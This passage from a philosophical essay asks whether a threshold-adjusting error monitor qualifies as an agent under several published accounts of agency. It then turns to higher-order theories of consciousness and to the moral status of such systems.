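*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently, which someone could test. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any valve, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit is an agent because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

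Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, its chance of cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it tries to go left the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. The two chances swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. If it keeps going right, then cheese wasn't what its rule was for.

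Kenton and colleagues make this precise with a two-layer diagram. One layer shows events, such as the mouse's choice and where it ends up. The other shows the mechanisms that govern each event, such as the mouse's rule for choosing and the slipperiness of the ice. Experimenters change one mechanism at a time and record which others respond. An event is a decision if the rule behind it responds to changes in what follows from the event. The goal is the outcome whose mechanism the rule ultimately responds to.

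An existing thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues say that for most systems that learn from rewards, the training process is likewise an agent, but the finished policy, which no longer changes, generally is not.

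At its first four stages, the example monitor fails for the same reason as the thermostat: nothing can move its threshold. To test stage 5, we can treat the alarm as the action and the threshold as the rule behind it. After its adjustment, the monitor flags 8 faulty steps and 15 sound ones. Suppose the people who check the steps decide that 6 of those 8 faults were harmless shortcuts and should count as sound. The same alarms now include 21 false alarms among 996 sound steps, a rate of 2.1%, so the monitor raises its threshold. It passes because its rule changed when its actions had different effects.

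Now suppose an engineer reverses the wiring, so that the alarm goes off when the score is below the threshold. Of the original 990 sound steps, 975 now trigger it, a false-alarm rate of 98.5%. The counting version can only raise its threshold, which causes more false alarms, just as the thermostat keeps cooling a cold room. The language-model version might detect this pattern and try lowering the threshold.

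Whether the system is an agent also depends on what counts as its action. If the action is changing the threshold, the rule behind it is to raise the threshold while the rate exceeds 2%. The counting version never changes that rule, so on this description it is not an agent, although it would be one together with an engineer who rewrites the rule when it stops working. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables a researcher includes. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the test also requires someone to label each variable by hand as an event or a mechanism, and that it gives only a yes or a no.

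MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how much better someone could predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse that can see which side the cheese is on scores 0.69 if it always goes towards the cheese. This is the natural logarithm of 2, the maximum for a choice between two options. The mouse scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and 0 if it moves at random. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

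This measure depends heavily on the supposed goal. At either of the example monitor's thresholds, most flagged steps are sound. Suppose this is true even of the steps it scores highest, and that the goal is to be right about each step, with a miss no worse than a false alarm. The best policy is then never to raise an alarm, so a permanently silent monitor would get the top score for goal-directedness. A researcher would have to give misses much more weight before the working monitor rated as more goal-directed than the silent one.

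### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Abel and colleagues conclude from difficulties like these that agency is always relative to a frame, a set of four choices someone has to make before asking whether a system is an agent.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends partly on where someone draws its boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, who may treat it as part of himself when he feels his way with it and as an object when he examines it. The answer also depends on the choice of variables, as Kenton's test illustrates, and on which goals count. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if rolling downhill were its goal. Someone must also decide which changes count as adapting. A thermostat responds differently to warm and cold rooms but follows the same rule all year, so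 it adapts only if a change in response is enough.

Two frames can easily lead to different conclusions about whether the monitor is an agent. In one, the boundary surrounds the whole monitor, the alarms are its actions, staying under 2% is a serious goal, and any change of threshold is adaptation, so the monitor is an agent. In the other, the boundary surrounds only the part that raises alarms, and another device changes its settings. Nothing inside that boundary adapts, so it contains no agent.

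Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that treating agency as frame-dependent makes it a property of a point of view rather than an objective feature of a system. But a property can be both relative to a frame and objective. A passenger's speed depends on the frame, yet it is a fact that she is moving at 100 miles an hour relative to the track. Abel and colleagues' claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary is easier to challenge. People must choose a boundary, but that doesn't make all boundaries equally good, and Barandiaran and colleagues would say that a cell defines its own boundary. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof and that nobody yet knows which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest that predictive success, as in Dennett's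 intentional stance, might provide one.

Kagan and colleagues want a test that looks at mechanisms and applies to any material, including the living nerve cells that some laboratories now grow on chips. They sort systems into three classes. A Class I system has no memory and passes its input on, perhaps louder or softer. A Class II system changes its input in a way that nobody could reverse, and may have a memory, but the form of the change stays fixed. In a Class III system the change itself changes, depending on what the system did before. If *T* is the operation that the system performs on its input and *R* is its output, then

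*T*(*t* + 1) = *G*(*T*(*t*), *R*(*t*)),

where *G* is the rule for updating the operation. Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

They illustrate the classes with simulations. In one, they fed the same smoothly varying signal into three devices and plotted output against input. For a simple thermostatic switch, the points fell on two straight lines. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has already received. Its plot formed a loop because the same input could give different outputs, and it kept retracing that loop. A memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that slowly drifted.

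Kagan and colleagues classify thermostats inconsistently. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use both names for a device that is either fully on or fully off. Such a device also doesn't meet their definition of Class I, because nobody can work out the exact temperature from the fact that the heating is on. They also say that even a thermostat that adjusts its own threshold belongs in Class I, which seems to put the example monitor there at every stage.

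Their simulations suggest a better reading. A clock controls the changes in the simulated switch, regardless of what the switch has been doing. In the self-adjusting memristor, the device's own recent activity controls the changes and pushes the device back towards a target. A thermostat that follows a timetable is like the switch. The example monitor at stage 5 is like the memristor, because its past alarms, once people have checked them, move its threshold towards a target of 2%. By the equation, the monitor belongs in Class III. This means only that it meets one necessary condition for agency, which the memristor, an electrical component, also meets.

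| Account | Ordinary thermostat | Counting version at stage 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Fails, since people supply its norm | Fails for the same reason |
| Kenton and colleagues | Fails alone, but passes together with its designers | Passes if the alarm is the action, and fails if the change of threshold is |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Scores well if the supposed goal is a steady temperature | May score below a silent monitor, depending on the supposed goal |
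| Abel and colleagues | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |
| Kagan and colleagues | Can't be an agent, though its class is unclear | Meets a necessary condition, on the most consistent reading |

Stage 5 makes a difference on two of these tests because the monitor's own record begins to change what it does. Neither test gives extra weight to a record for being about the monitor itself. An otherwise identical device that adjusted its threshold to the weather because its past forecasts had failed would do equally well.

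### Consciousness and moral status

Agency doesn't imply consciousness on any of these definitions, but self-observation is central to some theories of consciousness. David Armstrong described a long-distance lorry driver who suddenly realises that he has been driving for miles without being aware of it. He must have seen the road, since he didn't crash, but he wasn't aware of seeing it. Armstrong concluded that consciousness is a kind of perception of one's own mind, and William Lycan developed this into a theory of inner attention. David Rosenthal argued instead that a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought that she is in it. These are higher-order theories, since in each, one mental state makes another conscious by being about it.

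Alvin Goldman objected to higher-order theories in 1993 that a rock doesn't become conscious when someone thinks about it, so it is hard to see why a pain or a belief should. Defenders reply that their theories concern a creature's awareness of its own mental states, and a rock is neither mental nor a state of the person thinking about it. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that a monitor reading another model's activations would not make them conscious, just as a doctor's thought about a patient's pain doesn't make the pain conscious. Drawing the boundary around both systems and calling the reading self-observation doesn't help, because redescribing a machine can't create an experience. A higher-order theorist needs an independent account of what makes two states belong to one subject.

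Even a system that monitors itself may be very simple. In 1983 the philosopher Georges Rey argued that programmers could give an ordinary computer of the time rules of logic, a method for learning from evidence, preferences, sensors and the ability to form beliefs about its own beliefs. It would then have what many theories say consciousness requires, but hardly anyone would believe it was conscious. Most philosophers take this as an objection to the theories. Rey concluded, more radically, that consciousness as people ordinarily conceive of it may not exist.

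The counting version, which keeps count of its own mistakes, is even simpler than Rey's computer. Lycan responded to such cases by arguing that consciousness comes in degrees, so a device with very little self-monitoring would have very little consciousness. Rosenthal can reply that a tally isn't a thought. Both answers depend on whether the machine has mental states to monitor, which the experiments on introspection in language models haven't established.

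In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of 14 indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories, assuming that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. One indicator is metacognitive monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise. It comes from a higher-order theory which holds that the brain must constantly judge whether its activity reflects the world or only imagination and random firing. Another indicator requires a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions that is strongly guided by these judgements. Agency is a separate indicator that involves learning from feedback and balancing competing goals.

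The example monitor satisfies little of this list. It learns how often its alarms are wrong overall, but it doesn't assess whether a particular score is signal or noise, and it has no competing goals to balance. A monitor that did both would satisfy more of the list. Butlin and colleagues treat each indicator as a reason to think consciousness somewhat more likely, so satisfying one or two would still be weak evidence. Anyone who rejects their starting assumption, as most enactivists would, has no reason to count it as evidence at all.

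A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake. Kagan and colleagues say that meeting their condition for agency doesn't give a system moral status, because moral status generally requires consciousness. Ward treats agency, an understanding of other minds, and self-awareness as separate requirements for being a person. Self-awareness includes the ability to assess and change one's own goals, and Ward knew of no study that had tested an AI system for this ability. Ward adds that it might be wrong to try to control any AI systems that turned out to be persons.

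Being a person is a demanding standard, however, and moral status doesn't depend on it. A newborn baby in pain matters even though it has no view about its own motives, and even a simple program can observe itself, so self-observation is a poor guide to moral status. Someone who thinks that only feeling matters would ask whether the monitor feels anything, while someone who thinks that agency matters too would also ask whether it has aims that switching it off would frustrate. Deleting the counting version would frustrate only the engineer's aim of keeping false alarms under 2%.
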